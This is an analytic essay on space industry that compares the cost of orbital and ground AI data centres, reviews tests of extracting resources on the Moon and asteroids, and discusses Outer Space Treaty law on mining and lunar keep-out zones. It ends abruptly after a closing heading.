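Orbit is attractive for solar power because the sunlight is steady. Forethought estimates that a satellite orbiting above the line between day and night receives an average of 1,220–1,290 watts per square metre, compared with 270–410 at excellent sites on the ground. This is three to five times as much, less than the sevenfold advantage calculated from Binder's figures. Cheap silicon panels lose about 8% of their power each year in orbit, so the satellite has to carry 50% more panels than it needs at first.

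With panels like Starlink's, this works out at 17.6 kilograms of solar equipment for each kilowatt of continuous power. The panels themselves cost $1,198 per kilowatt, so

cost per kilowatt = $1,198 + 17.6 × launch cost per kilogram

At a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, an orbital plant would cost about $27,500. At $250 per kilogram it would cost about $5,600, the same as Forethought's estimate for a ground plant with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather. A ground plant without gas needs so many batteries that it costs about $20,300, which an orbital plant would match at a launch price of roughly $1,100 per kilogram. At $50 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that power in orbit would cost $25–45 per megawatt-hour, less than any present source on Earth.

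The $250 threshold is too favourable to orbit because it counts the whole cost of the ground plant against the first five years, although solar farms last much longer. If investors spread that cost over 20 years at 8% interest, orbit would match the ground plant's cost only at a launch price of about $60 per kilogram, or somewhat more once the ground plant needed new batteries. Forethought's full cost model spreads the cost over 20 years, which helps explain why it requires a lower launch price.

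Cooling is less of a problem than many critics assume. The radiators for a gigawatt would cover more than a square kilometre, but they could be light. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed 175–360 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with 13 for the radiators on the International Space Station. Cooling would then be 2–5% of the total cost, less than on the ground.

Nobody has flown radiators that good at close to this scale. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt would cost over $8 billion more if engineers couldn't improve on the 1990s design, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. Even this estimate seems to assume that the old radiators would run warmer than they do on the station. At 13 watts per kilogram, they would weigh 77,000 tonnes and cost $19 billion to launch.

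Repairs are a bigger difficulty. When a chip fails on the ground, a technician replaces it, but in orbit its share of the solar panels and radiators goes to waste. Forethought uses a failure rate of 9% a year, based on a large cluster of chips that Meta ran on Earth. At that rate, 38% of the chips fail within five years (1 − 0.91⁵), so the model adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. That falls between the roughly 25% extra an operator would need to keep average capacity at the target and the 60% extra needed to have full capacity on the last day. The failure rate could be too low for chips that have been through a rocket launch and years of radiation. In ground tests, Google's AI chips survived 20 times the radiation dose expected over five years, but those tests covered only a few chips.

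Orbital data centres would also do only some kinds of AI work. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and today's laser links between satellites are far too slow. Answering users' requests is easier, since each request can run on one satellite.

Forethought's two scenarios show how uncertain its forecast is. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and about 1,100 launches in 2031 put 4 gigawatts into orbit. By then, 100 gigawatts may already have been added on the ground. In the fast one, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse by 2027, and up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. The fast scenario is still possible after the successful catch in November, but that scenario also requires more than 10,000 launches a year, and SpaceX has made only two orbital Starship flights. Chip factories may become the main limit before rockets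 do.

Other analysts are more pessimistic. Thunder Said Energy's *Data centers in space* estimates that orbital data centres would cost twice as much as those on Earth, and identifies space debris as the problem most likely to make them unworkable, because their solar arrays are such large targets. In the cost model *Orbital AI Data Centers*, they never become as cheap as data centres on the ground. Its central estimate falls from 3.6 times the ground cost in 2026 to 2.3 times in 2040, and its optimistic case stays at 1.5 times.

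The two models differ mostly in their running costs. In *Orbital AI Data Centers*, satellite operating costs keep orbit expensive however cheap launch becomes. Forethought assumes that operating costs are close to zero, apart from replacing failed hardware. Starlink partly supports this assumption, because its satellites already avoid collisions automatically, making over 300,000 manoeuvres a year. But they are much simpler than satellites full of AI chips, so Forethought's estimate is probably too low.

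Sources disagree less about present costs. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) estimates that a data center costs $75 per watt in orbit and $17 per watt on the ground, excluding chips, and attributes most of the difference to launch. Forethought's slow scenario implies a satellite mass of about 41 kilograms per kilowatt if each flight carries 150 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching that mass would cost $61 per watt, close to the $58 difference between Futurum's two figures.

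### Starmind and its competitors

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) describes the conditions. The satellites will fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, but the FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for those below 600 kilometres, and four of the six altitude bands are higher than that. SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040, or it loses the licence. Amazon, a competitor, had asked the FCC to refuse, calling the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

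Musk says the first satellite, AI1, could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that the satellite will use a version of a standard Nvidia server rack, and that on 1 December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for the project. SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February, so it can be its own first customer and doesn't have to wait for outside orders.

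At the time of that purchase, Musk described a goal of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. Each tonne would supply 100 kilowatts of computing, adding 100 gigawatts annually. That allows 10 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. In Forethought's most optimistic estimate, the solar panels and radiators alone weigh about 11 kilograms per kilowatt, which exceeds that limit even without the chips.

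If each Starmind satellite used 150 kilowatts, a plausible figure for such a rack, the million satellites would use 150 gigawatts. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, they would weigh about 6 million tonnes and take 41,000 Starship flights to launch. Replacing them every five years would require about 8,200 flights a year, more than 50 times the number regulators now allow. Yet 150 gigawatts is less than 1% of the energy people use today, so even the complete constellation would do almost nothing to free an economy from Earth's limits. Building it would, however, give SpaceX a great deal of experience with rockets and satellites.

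The other projects are much smaller.

| Project | Planned satellites | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Up to 1,000,000 | Authorized; first satellite possible in 2027 |
| Starcloud (American startup) | 88,000 | One 60-kilogram test satellite, launched in 2025 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Up to 51,600 | Applied to the FCC in March 2026 |
| Suncatcher (Google) | No total announced | Radiation tests of chips on the ground |
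| Three-Body (China) | More than the present 12 | 12 satellites working, one AI model run in orbit |

Google is trying to solve the problem of slow links by designing tight clusters of satellites, a kilometre or less apart, whose lasers might carry one or two trillion bits a second. That could make some training possible, but the satellites would have to hold formation very precisely. Starcloud would avoid the problem by docking 40-megawatt modules to a single large station, which would require assembly in space on a scale nobody has tried. Blue Origin has the advantage of owning its rocket, while Google and Starcloud would have to buy launches, possibly from SpaceX.

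China's twelve Three-Body satellites have already run Qwen3, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the consulting firm BCG reports that China plans a "space cloud" by 2030. The satellites are a demonstration, but they show that China is limited more by its rockets than by its ability to run AI in orbit.

SpaceX might find it worthwhile to build orbital data centres at a loss. Forethought points out that if SpaceX were the only cheap launcher for several years, it could secure good orbits and suppliers before competitors had comparable rockets. The FCC's deadlines limit this a little, since SpaceX can't hold a million places in orbit indefinitely without using them.

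### What space can send home

Starlink is the best existing example of an industry in space that earns money on Earth. According to Via Satellite, it had 10.3 million subscribers paying an average of $66 a month at the end of March 2026, or about $8 billion a year. That is only about 0.03% of American output, even though Starlink accounted for about two thirds of the mass the world launched in 2025. An industry can therefore make up much of what is in orbit and still be a small part of the world economy. Starlink's revenue per subscriber also fell by a third as the number of subscribers grew 4.5-fold from 2023.

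Computing is the most promising product because its results weigh nothing and add almost no heat when they arrive. But while Earth still has room for data centres, moving chips into orbit adds little output, because the same chips would do the same work on the ground. The gain is then at most the 18% saving in Forethought's best case. The benefit becomes large only once Earth runs short of power or sites, or once factories in space make chips that Earth couldn't have made.

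Power is harder to send. Forethought notes that the three-to-fivefold advantage in sunlight wouldn't hold for energy beamed to Earth. The satellite has to turn electricity into microwaves or laser light, and a receiver on the ground has to turn it back. If half the energy were lost along the way, the advantage would shrink to 1.5–2.5 times, and the transmitter and receiver would add to the cost. A satellite in low orbit also passes over any one receiver in minutes, so steady delivery requires a much higher orbit or receivers around the world.

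Metals have a similar problem. Steel sells for less than a dollar a kilogram and copper for around ten, so if bringing cargo down cost even $100 per kilogram, only precious metals would be profitable to ship. World mines produce only about 200 tonnes of platinum a year, so a few large deliveries would push down the price. Automated factories might make cheap heat shields in space and lower the cost of the trip, but a kilogram arriving from the Moon would still release about 60 megajoules as it slowed down in the atmosphere, roughly three times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel on Earth. An economy limited by how much waste heat Earth can shed would do better to make its steel on Earth.

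This affects how to count space industry in a country's share of world output. Suppose a leader and its rival each produce 100 units on Earth, and the leader produces another 900 in space. If 880 of those go into building more equipment in space and 20 are sent to Earth as computation, the leader has 91% of total output but only 55% of what people on Earth can use. National accounts would normally show the 91% figure, because new equipment counts as investment.

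The 55% is closer to the leader's present advantage in living standards or in what its government can buy at home. The 91% is a better guide to the future, since the leader could later switch the equipment to computing or weapons, but the value of that equipment depends on whether the leader ever finds a use for it. If computation is the only thing worth sending home, the value of a billionfold increase in energy depends on how much buyers on Earth will pay for each additional unit of computation. Starlink's falling revenue per subscriber is a reason to expect a less than billionfold gain in value.

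## Hardware tests: what has been made from material in space?

A cheap rocket can put a seed factory on the Moon, but the factory still has to work there. Engineers can test a process on Earth with simulated lunar soil, then test it in space at small scale, and finally run it in space as a production line. Nobody has yet run a production line on material found in space. The only product that anyone has announced making in space from such material is 122 grams of oxygen.

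### Oxygen, metal and solar cells

The oxygen came from MOXIE, a device about the size of a microwave oven that travelled to Mars on NASA's Perseverance rover. It pumped in the thin Martian air, which is mostly carbon dioxide, and used electricity to split an oxygen atom off each molecule. According to JPL's *NASA’s Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023), it ran 16 times between 2021 and August 2023. At its best it made 12 grams an hour, twice NASA's goal, and the oxygen was at least 98% pure.

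NASA has estimated that a rocket taking four astronauts off Mars would need about 25 tonnes of oxygen, which MOXIE would take about 240 years to make at its best rate. At that rate, the 17-kilogram device could have made its own mass in oxygen in about two months of continuous running, but oxygen isn't a material from which another MOXIE could be built. MOXIE also avoided the hard part of mining, digging and crushing, because it made oxygen from air, whereas the Moon's oxygen is in rock.

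So far, engineers have extracted oxygen from lunar-type rock only on Earth. In 2023 a NASA team did it with a laser in a vacuum chamber. Blue Origin's process, Blue Alchemist, melts simulated soil at around 1,600 °C and passes a current through it. Oxygen bubbles off at one electrode while iron, silicon and aluminium collect at the other. Blue Origin (2023) announced that it could make solar cells and aluminium wire from simulated soil in its laboratory. The system passed its critical design review in September 2025. The next step is an autonomous test in a simulated lunar environment in 2026, according to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*. Blue Origin (2024) says NASA is paying for development up to level 6 of NASA's nine-level readiness scale. Level 6 means a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which can be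 on the ground.

Unlike the acid chemistry in NASA's 1980 factory, the process needs no water or toxic chemicals, so it has no scarce fluorine or sodium to lose. Solar cells and wire are also sensible first products, since a growing factory always needs more power. But the 2025 announcement doesn't include the output rate or the electrodes' lifetime in molten rock, both of which would affect how quickly a plant could produce its own mass. The effect of the Moon's weaker gravity is also unknown. Bubbles rise more slowly there and could cling to the electrode, blocking the current.

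### Samples at $9.5 million a gram

Spacecraft have at least collected material from asteroids. NASA reports that its OSIRIS-REx mission brought back 121.6 grams from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, the largest asteroid sample so far. The Planetary Society's *OSIRIS-REx, NASA's sample return mission to asteroid Bennu* puts the cost at $1.16 billion over 15 years, or about $9.5 million per gram. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams in 2020, at tens of millions of dollars per gram.

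Treating these as mining costs would be unfair, because most of the money went on scientific instruments, a one-off spacecraft and years of study. The quantities better show how much progress is still needed. NASA's 1980 factory would process about half a tonne of soil an hour. Robots have brought back about 4 kilograms from the Moon and asteroids combined, enough to supply it for half a minute. The 382 kilograms that Apollo astronauts collected would last 45 minutes.

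China has now sampled an asteroid as well. On 5 December 2026, its Tianwen-2 probe matched the rotation of the asteroid 2016 HO3 from 30 metres up, descended, and collected material with brushes and jets of gas (Xinhua, *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling*, 2026). The probe did the final navigation itself. David reports in *China Asteroid Explorer Snags Samples* (2026) that this is the smallest body ever sampled. At this early stage, America's huge lead in launch capacity hasn't given it a similar lead in handling asteroids.

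### Private attempts

Companies have tried to do the same things for much less money, and most have failed, including Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, the best-known asteroid miners of the 2010s. A later company, AstroForge, launched a toaster-sized satellite in April 2023 to test a small refinery in orbit, using imitation asteroid material from Earth. Snowden reports in *An update on Missions 1 and 2* that the company received data from the satellite but couldn't send it commands, so it never switched the refinery on.

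AstroForge's next spacecraft, Odin, launched in February 2025 to fly past an asteroid that might be metallic. The company gave it up for lost on 6 March. *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*, in The Space Review, reports that Odin cost $3.5 million, which is about 1/330 of the price of OSIRIS-REx. Losing spacecraft at that price may be a good way to learn, provided AstroForge learns something new each time. Odin and the company's previous spacecraft failed in the same general way, in that people on the ground couldn't control them. AstroForge now plans a 2027 mission that will need no commands after it leaves the rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). A satellite with that ability could have started its own refinery without a command from the ground.

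Another startup, Karman+, hopes to dig up about a kilogram of asteroid material in 2027 with a spacecraft that costs less than $17 million. That would be about $17,000 per gram, more than 500 times cheaper than OSIRIS-REx, although Karman+ would leave the material in space. It eventually wants water to fuel its own spacecraft.

The Moon is closer, but private landers have had trouble there too. Of the seven that set out between 2019 and 2025, only Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright. Its drill got about a metre into the ground. A few days later, Intuitive Machines landed a NASA drill near the south pole, but the lander fell on its side and left the drill with no ground to drill into. Astrobotic's Peregrine never reached the Moon because a helium valve failed to close properly soon after launch in January 2024, according to Space Daily's *Astrobotic spent 19 years building lunar landers without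 a venture-capital war chest* (2026). Astrobotic's second lander was still awaiting environmental tests in June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic showcases Griffin-1 lander ahead of environmental testing in California* (2026).

Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in 2026, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) describes NASA's search for another way to launch the company's first lunar lander.

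### Making things in orbit

People have made and assembled far more in Earth orbit, but always from material they launched. Astronauts on the International Space Station printed a plastic wrench in 2014 from a design that engineers sent up by radio, and a European printer on the station made its first steel parts in 2024. The company Varda grew crystals of an HIV drug in a small capsule and brought them back to Earth in 2024. Astronauts and robot arms assembled the station, which weighs about 420 tonnes, from modules built on Earth.

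Robots have done some repairs as well. Operators on the ground have used Dextre, a two-armed robot on the station, to swap failed electrical units for spares. For several years, SpaceLogistics, a subsidiary of Northrop Grumman, has attached small tugs to ageing satellites to take over their steering. NASA planned a mission in which a robot would refuel one satellite and assemble an antenna from separate pieces, but cancelled it in 2024 after long delays and cost overruns.

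The table compares these results with what the 1980 factory would need.

| Step | On Earth | In space, at small scale | Needed by the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | Prototype excavators in simulated soil | Samples, and holes up to about 3 metres deep | Half a tonne of soil an hour |
| Refining | Oxygen, iron, silicon and aluminium from simulated soil | Oxygen from Martian air | 18 elements from lunar soil |
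| Making parts | Solar cells and wire from simulated soil | Plastic and steel parts from Earth materials | Every part of every machine |
| Assembly | Routine in factories, with human help | Large modules from Earth | Whole machines, with nobody there |
| Repair | Routine, mostly by people | Robots swap in spares from Earth | Robots fit spares made on the Moon |
| Power at night | Not a difficulty | About 70 watts | 1.7 megawatts to keep running |

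Nobody has refined soil in space, made a part from it, or used such parts to build or repair a machine. These steps determine closure, so the percentages in the engineering models have not yet been tested in space.

Nuclear power can keep equipment running through the lunar night. Apollo astronauts left experiment stations that ran for years on nuclear generators of about 70 watts each, and NASA is developing a nuclear-powered rover to work through the night and in permanently dark craters, according to Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026). A factory would need thousands of times more power. Near the poles, tall solar arrays could avoid most of the darkness. *Spiral solar tower promises near-continuous power for Moon bases* (Szondy, 2026) describes Blue Origin's plan for a 20-metre tower that would unfold from a lander and supply just over 10 kilowatts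 almost continuously. Running the 1980 factory would take about 170 of these towers.

### Plans for the Moon

SpaceX has announced the most ambitious plan. On 4 August 2026 Musk told investors that the company would build factories on the Moon to make Starmind satellites, with robots doing much of the work. The factories would make solar panels and radiators, and later a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws satellites into space without a rocket. He said this could launch 1,000 times "the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence", or perhaps a million times. Wall's *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (2026) notes that Musk gave no details about the robots. He also gave no design or budget that outsiders could check, so the plan is only a statement of intent for now.

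Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* quotes Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, who thinks the plan is reasonable because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. His reason is mistaken, since Starship's fuel and ground operations together should cost only about $13 per kilogram. A better argument is that leaving the Moon takes so little energy that a mass driver could replace the rocket.

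Importing chips could cancel much of the benefit of building satellites on the Moon. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes satellites made from lunar materials with chips from Earth (Osmonbekov 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). A 2025 Nvidia server rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 130 kilowatts, or roughly 10 kilograms per kilowatt. By Metzger's ratio, landing 10 kilograms on the Moon requires launching 40 kilograms to low orbit. A complete satellite in Forethought's slow scenario weighs 41 kilograms per kilowatt, so SpaceX could launch it from Earth with about the same number of rockets. The lunar factory makes more sense if SpaceX sends bare chips, which are much lighter than racks, or if it flies the panels and radiators to Earth orbit and attaches the racks there.

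On 7 November 2026, NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for lunar delivery orders worth up to $10 billion in total over the next decade. At Astrobotic's list price for Peregrine, $1.2 million per kilogram, $10 billion would land about 8 tonnes, close to the 7.7 tonnes of equipment with which Metzger's plan begins. Bigger landers should be far cheaper per kilogram, but NASA intends to send scientific instruments, power systems and communications equipment, and hasn't ordered a workshop that could copy itself.

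Osmonbekov describes a schedule in which NASA builds up power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, then makes the base liveable. Kovac gives 2032 as the date for a finished base with a nuclear reactor. The slower schedule seems more likely, given the landers' record.

China and Russia agreed in 2021 to build the International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole. They are aiming for a basic version by about 2035 and signed a memorandum in 2025 on a nuclear power plant for it. Before then, China wants its Chang'e-8 lander to try making bricks from lunar soil. Russia's part looks doubtful because its only lunar lander since Soviet times crashed in 2023. China's part looks much more credible because it has returned samples from both the near and far sides of the Moon. If Chang'e-8 flies on time, it could be the first to make something solid on the Moon.

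### How much could AI speed this up?

A sceptic would say that this is all far from an autonomous factory. Small, separate teams are working on drills, refineries, printers and landers, and no one has yet connected two of the steps in space using local material. Once machines are connected in a line, the whole line stops whenever one of them does. If six machines each work 95% of the time, the line runs 74% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, it runs only 26%. In Metzger's model, halving the machines' working time made the final industry about 250 times smaller.

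The usual reply is that the pace of today's projects is a poor guide because AI would do the design and much of the testing. OSIRIS-REx gives some idea of how much time AI could save. NASA approved the mission in 2011 and launched it in 2016, and it reached the asteroid Bennu in December 2018, according to Universe Today's *OSIRIS-REx’s Final Haul*. It took its sample in October 2020, left in May 2021 and returned to Earth in September 2023. The two flights took about four and a half of those twelve years. The rest went to design, construction, surveying the asteroid and waiting for a good departure date, and AI could probably cut most of that time. Tianwen-2 has already shortened the survey stage, taking five months from arrival to first contact, compared with 22 months for OSIRIS-REx.

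Flight time is harder to reduce. Tianwen-2 needed more than a year to reach an asteroid that stays close to Earth as both orbit the Sun. A faster route takes more propellant, and better software can only help a little. The Moon is a few days away, which makes it much better for repeated trials, but a full lunar day and night lasts 29.5 days. Testing whether a machine can survive 50 lunar nights therefore takes about four years.

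Engineers can save some of that time by running hot and cold cycles faster in a chamber on Earth, or by landing 20 versions of a machine at once instead of one after another. They would still need the real trial to find problems that the chamber didn't reproduce. Tests can also find faults that aren't in the design. The first version of AstroForge's Odin failed a vibration test in March 2024 because the foam inside one panel had cracked, a manufacturing defect that studying the drawings would not have revealed.

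Slow trials could help whoever starts them early. Suppose two countries automate at the same time, but one has already finished three years of lunar trials that the other has yet to begin. If both start at the same size and double every year, that lead gives the first country 89% of their combined total. The first country needn't have the best AI. Its advantage would be smaller if the second country could learn from its published results, and NASA publishes a great deal.

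## Law and state practice: what may a first arrival take?

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty largely determines what a leader with machines working on the Moon would be allowed to keep. Diplomats negotiated it before anyone had landed there, and their main worry was that the United States or the Soviet Union would claim the Moon or put nuclear weapons in orbit. The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty* lists 118 parties, including every country that launches large rockets.

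### What the treaty covers

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, and guarantees "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". Exploration and use must benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, but the treaty doesn't specify how much of the benefit a state must share, or with whom. Article II bars "national appropriation" of space or celestial bodies "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...". A country therefore can't gain title to land by planting a flag or running a base on it, no matter how long the base has been there.

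Article VI of the treaty makes a government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them, so companies are not exempt just because only states signed the treaty. Governments are still working out how to do this. A communications regulator gave SpaceX permission for Starmind, and the US Office of Space Commerce was still revising its proposal for authorizing new kinds of mission in spring 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Office Of Space Commerce Releases Updated Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026).

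Under Article VIII, whoever owns an object on Earth still owns it after launch, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it. This also applies to objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", so nobody could lawfully take over a leader's seed factory. The copies that the factory makes are less clearly protected, because Article VIII refers to objects launched into space, and at 99% closure each copy would consist almost entirely of lunar soil. The owner could argue that "constructed" covers the copies, but would have a stronger case if it already owned the soil. The current UN talks are working from *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), which leaves a register of objects built from space resources to possible later negotiations.

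Under Article IX, states must act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties, and must consult them before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. After consulting, a state may go ahead despite objections. *“Due Regard” in Outer Space*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points out that no authoritative act defines "due regard" and no state practice shows what it requires in space.

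Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave one year after giving notice. A year is a long warning today, but an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. A country that left might still be bound by the ban on claiming territory, because many lawyers think the ban has become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

### Who owns what a machine digs up?

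The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention mining, so lawyers disagree about whether its ban on claiming territory also bans owning material removed from that territory.

In United Nations' *Outer Space*, a transcript of the UN legal subcommittee's April 2026 session, the US delegate argues that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does not limit ownership of resources once someone has removed them from their place on or below the surface, and that the freedom of use in Article I permits the removal. The usual comparison is with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Past practice gives this view some support. The United States has treated its 382 kilograms of Apollo samples as its own property for over fifty years, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned three specks of Soviet lunar soil for $442,500, apparently without any government objecting.

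Canada's delegate also argued from the wording of Article I, which makes the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind". Canada reads this phrase to mean that everyone may use space, including its resources. It distinguishes the phrase from "common heritage", which suggests shared ownership and comes from the Moon Agreement, a later treaty that most states never joined.

Russia starts from a different premise, that resources are an integral part of outer space. The rules for outer space then apply to them too, including Article II's ban on appropriation, so on this view mining the Moon means appropriating part of it. A related objection is that a government can't give a company ownership of lunar ore unless the government owned it first. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna maintains in its *Iran Statement at the 65 Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS* (2026) that the ban covers private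 entities and individuals as well as states. The samples are a weak precedent for an industry that might use up whole deposits, because scientists took small amounts for research.

Germany's position lies in between. Its delegate thought the treaty clearly allows research and limited use of resources to support a mission, but that anything broader raises open legal questions. This seems the best reading of the text. "Use" must include some consumption, since astronauts who melt ice for drinking water use it up, and hardly anyone would call that annexation. But the words "by means of use" in Article II imply that some uses amount to appropriation, and the treaty gives no test for where that begins. An industry that started lawfully and grew a thousandfold would at some point raise this question.

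### National laws and two rival agreements

Under the general law of treaties, the parties' later practice can settle a treaty's meaning if it shows that they agree on it. Governments that want to allow mining therefore have a reason to pass laws and sign declarations long before anyone can mine.

The US Congress passed the first national law on space resources in 2015. It entitles American citizens to own, transport, use and sell any space resources they obtain, as long as they respect the country's international obligations, and it states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 to attract companies, the United Arab Emirates followed in 2019, and Japan's 2021 act sets out how a licensed company acquires ownership of what it extracts. These laws give title to extracted material, but not to the deposit it came from.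 Under the American law, a US company could sell its lunar ice in the United States but could not order a Chinese company away from the same crater.

The first licences were for very small amounts. In 2020 NASA offered a few companies between $1 and $15,000 each for a little lunar soil, mostly to establish that such a sale was possible. Japan and Luxembourg licensed the lunar company ispace and its European subsidiary to fulfil their contracts, but both of ispace's landers crashed.

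The Artemis Accords are a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries introduced in 2020. By late April 2026 they had 63 signatories, according to a NASA text that appears in El Dispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026). Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation, which leaves open that some extraction might. Sixty-three is a little over half the number of parties to the 1967 treaty, but China and Russia, two of the few countries that can reach the Moon, have not signed. Without them, it would be hard to argue that the treaty's parties generally agree on this point.

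The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and bans ownership of those resources while they are still in place. It commits its parties to set up an international regime to manage mining when it is about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. Only 17 states belong to the Agreement, and none of them has launched a person into orbit. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, a year after giving notice.

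Even if more states had joined, the agreement would still have left the hard bargaining until mining was about to begin, when a leader with working machines would have the least reason to make concessions.

### The talks in Vienna

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to agree on principles for mining. It works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The group drafting the principles began work in 2022 and is due to finish in 2027, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The General Assembly might then adopt the result as a resolution. In April 2026 the group's chair, the Australian law professor Steven Freeland, promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six further meetings, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session's close, also titled *Outer Space*.

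Freeland and his vice-chair, Ayman Ahmed of Egypt, set aside a separate part of their July 2025 draft for provisions that lacked a common understanding. That part included the Artemis Accords' sentence about extraction and appropriation, which was still there in October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

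The table gives the main positions from the April 2026 transcript.

| State or group | Owning what one extracts | Other points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful after removal | Non-binding principles only; too early to discuss sharing benefits |
| Canada | Everyone may use resources; national laws carry out the treaty | Wants guidance on writing such laws |
| Russia | Objects to national laws that permit it | Objects to security zones around mines |
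| G77 and China | Concerned about such laws | Equitable access; perhaps an instrument on commercial activity |
| Germany | Limited use for missions is lawful; more is an open question | Protection for scientific sites |
| South Africa | National laws can't settle the question | Prior notice and benefit-sharing |
| Iran | Ban covers companies and individuals | A binding framework |
| Brazil | Its law foresees mining, but it will wait for international rules | Benefit-sharing and data-sharing |

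China supported the statement by the G77, a large group of developing countries, but its own statement was milder. The Chinese delegate asked for a proper balance between the freedom to use resources and the ban on appropriation, and suggested a register of operations. China plans a lunar base and could become the leader itself, so it has good reason not to argue too strongly against mining. Among countries with large space programmes, Russia is the clearest opponent of the American reading.

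Signing the Accords hasn't ended the disagreement either. The delegate from Colombia, a signatory, warned that the most capable countries and companies could end up with "de facto appropriation".

Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, expect the principles to be a compromise that could win wide support without resolving the fundamental disagreements. Malysheva (2026), in *Some Trends on Current Developments in International Space Law*, sees a broader pattern in which treaty-making has stalled and national laws and non-binding texts fill the gap. Both accounts fit the April session. If the committee reaches consensus in 2027 by leaving out the sentence on extraction, the legal dispute will continue, with a leader's lawyers citing their own statutes and its opponents citing Article II.

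### Control without a claim

A country could control a place on the Moon without claiming it. The simplest way is to put something there that others must not disturb. Machines on the Moon can endanger each other. Dust from a landing rocket can fly for kilometres because there is no air to slow it, and it can sandblast whatever it hits.

The Artemis Accords deal with this through safety zones, areas in which operators notify each other and coordinate their work. The zones are supposed to be temporary, match the size of the hazard and respect free access. Chile's delegate accepted that there could be technical reasons for them but feared they would exclude others in practice, and proposed making them temporary and non-exclusive. In Freeland and Ahmed's draft, safety zones are among the provisions on which there is no common understanding, and their permitted size and duration are among the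 topics listed for later.

The high places near the lunar poles that get almost constant sunlight cover only about one square kilometre in total. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how someone might gain sole use of one of these peaks with just a solar telescope, without making any claim to it. The telescope would need to work undisturbed, so others would have to keep away in the name of science.

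A nuclear reactor would give other countries a stronger reason to keep away. In a directive dated 31 July 2025, NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up its plans for a lunar reactor, according to Good Morning America. According to the directive, reproduced in NASA Watch's *Let's Do Nukes on the Moon*, China and Russia had announced a joint lunar reactor at least three times since March 2024. Duffy warned that the first country to build one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" and so hinder American plans. Such a zone would rest on due regard, since other countries would have to avoid interfering with sensitive equipment, according to Scientific American. Power Magazine adds that the owner could justify it as protection from radiation.

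Duffy was blunter with reporters. He said that part of the Moon has both ice and sunlight, and "We want to get there first and claim that for America" (The Washington Times, 2025). A claim in the legal sense would breach Article II. The directive's own argument is more careful, and it applies equally to both sides, since an American reactor could keep the Chinese out if a Chinese one could keep Americans out.

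A keep-out zone with a radius of one kilometre would cover only about three of the Moon's 38 million square kilometres, but a few such zones in the right places could cover much of the sunny ground where industry grows fastest in Metzger's model. The reactor itself would matter much less, because the factory NASA proposed in 1980 would need 17 of the 100-kilowatt reactors Duffy wanted.

Two articles of the Outer Space Treaty work against permanent exclusion. Article I guarantees free access, and Article XII opens lunar stations to visitors from other parties, with reasonable notice and on the basis of reciprocity. But the right to visit a station doesn't include a right to mine there, and a rival with no station of its own might have no access to offer in return. If an installation runs for decades and nobody else may move it, its operator comes close to possessing the site permanently.

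### A mine, an asteroid and a swarm

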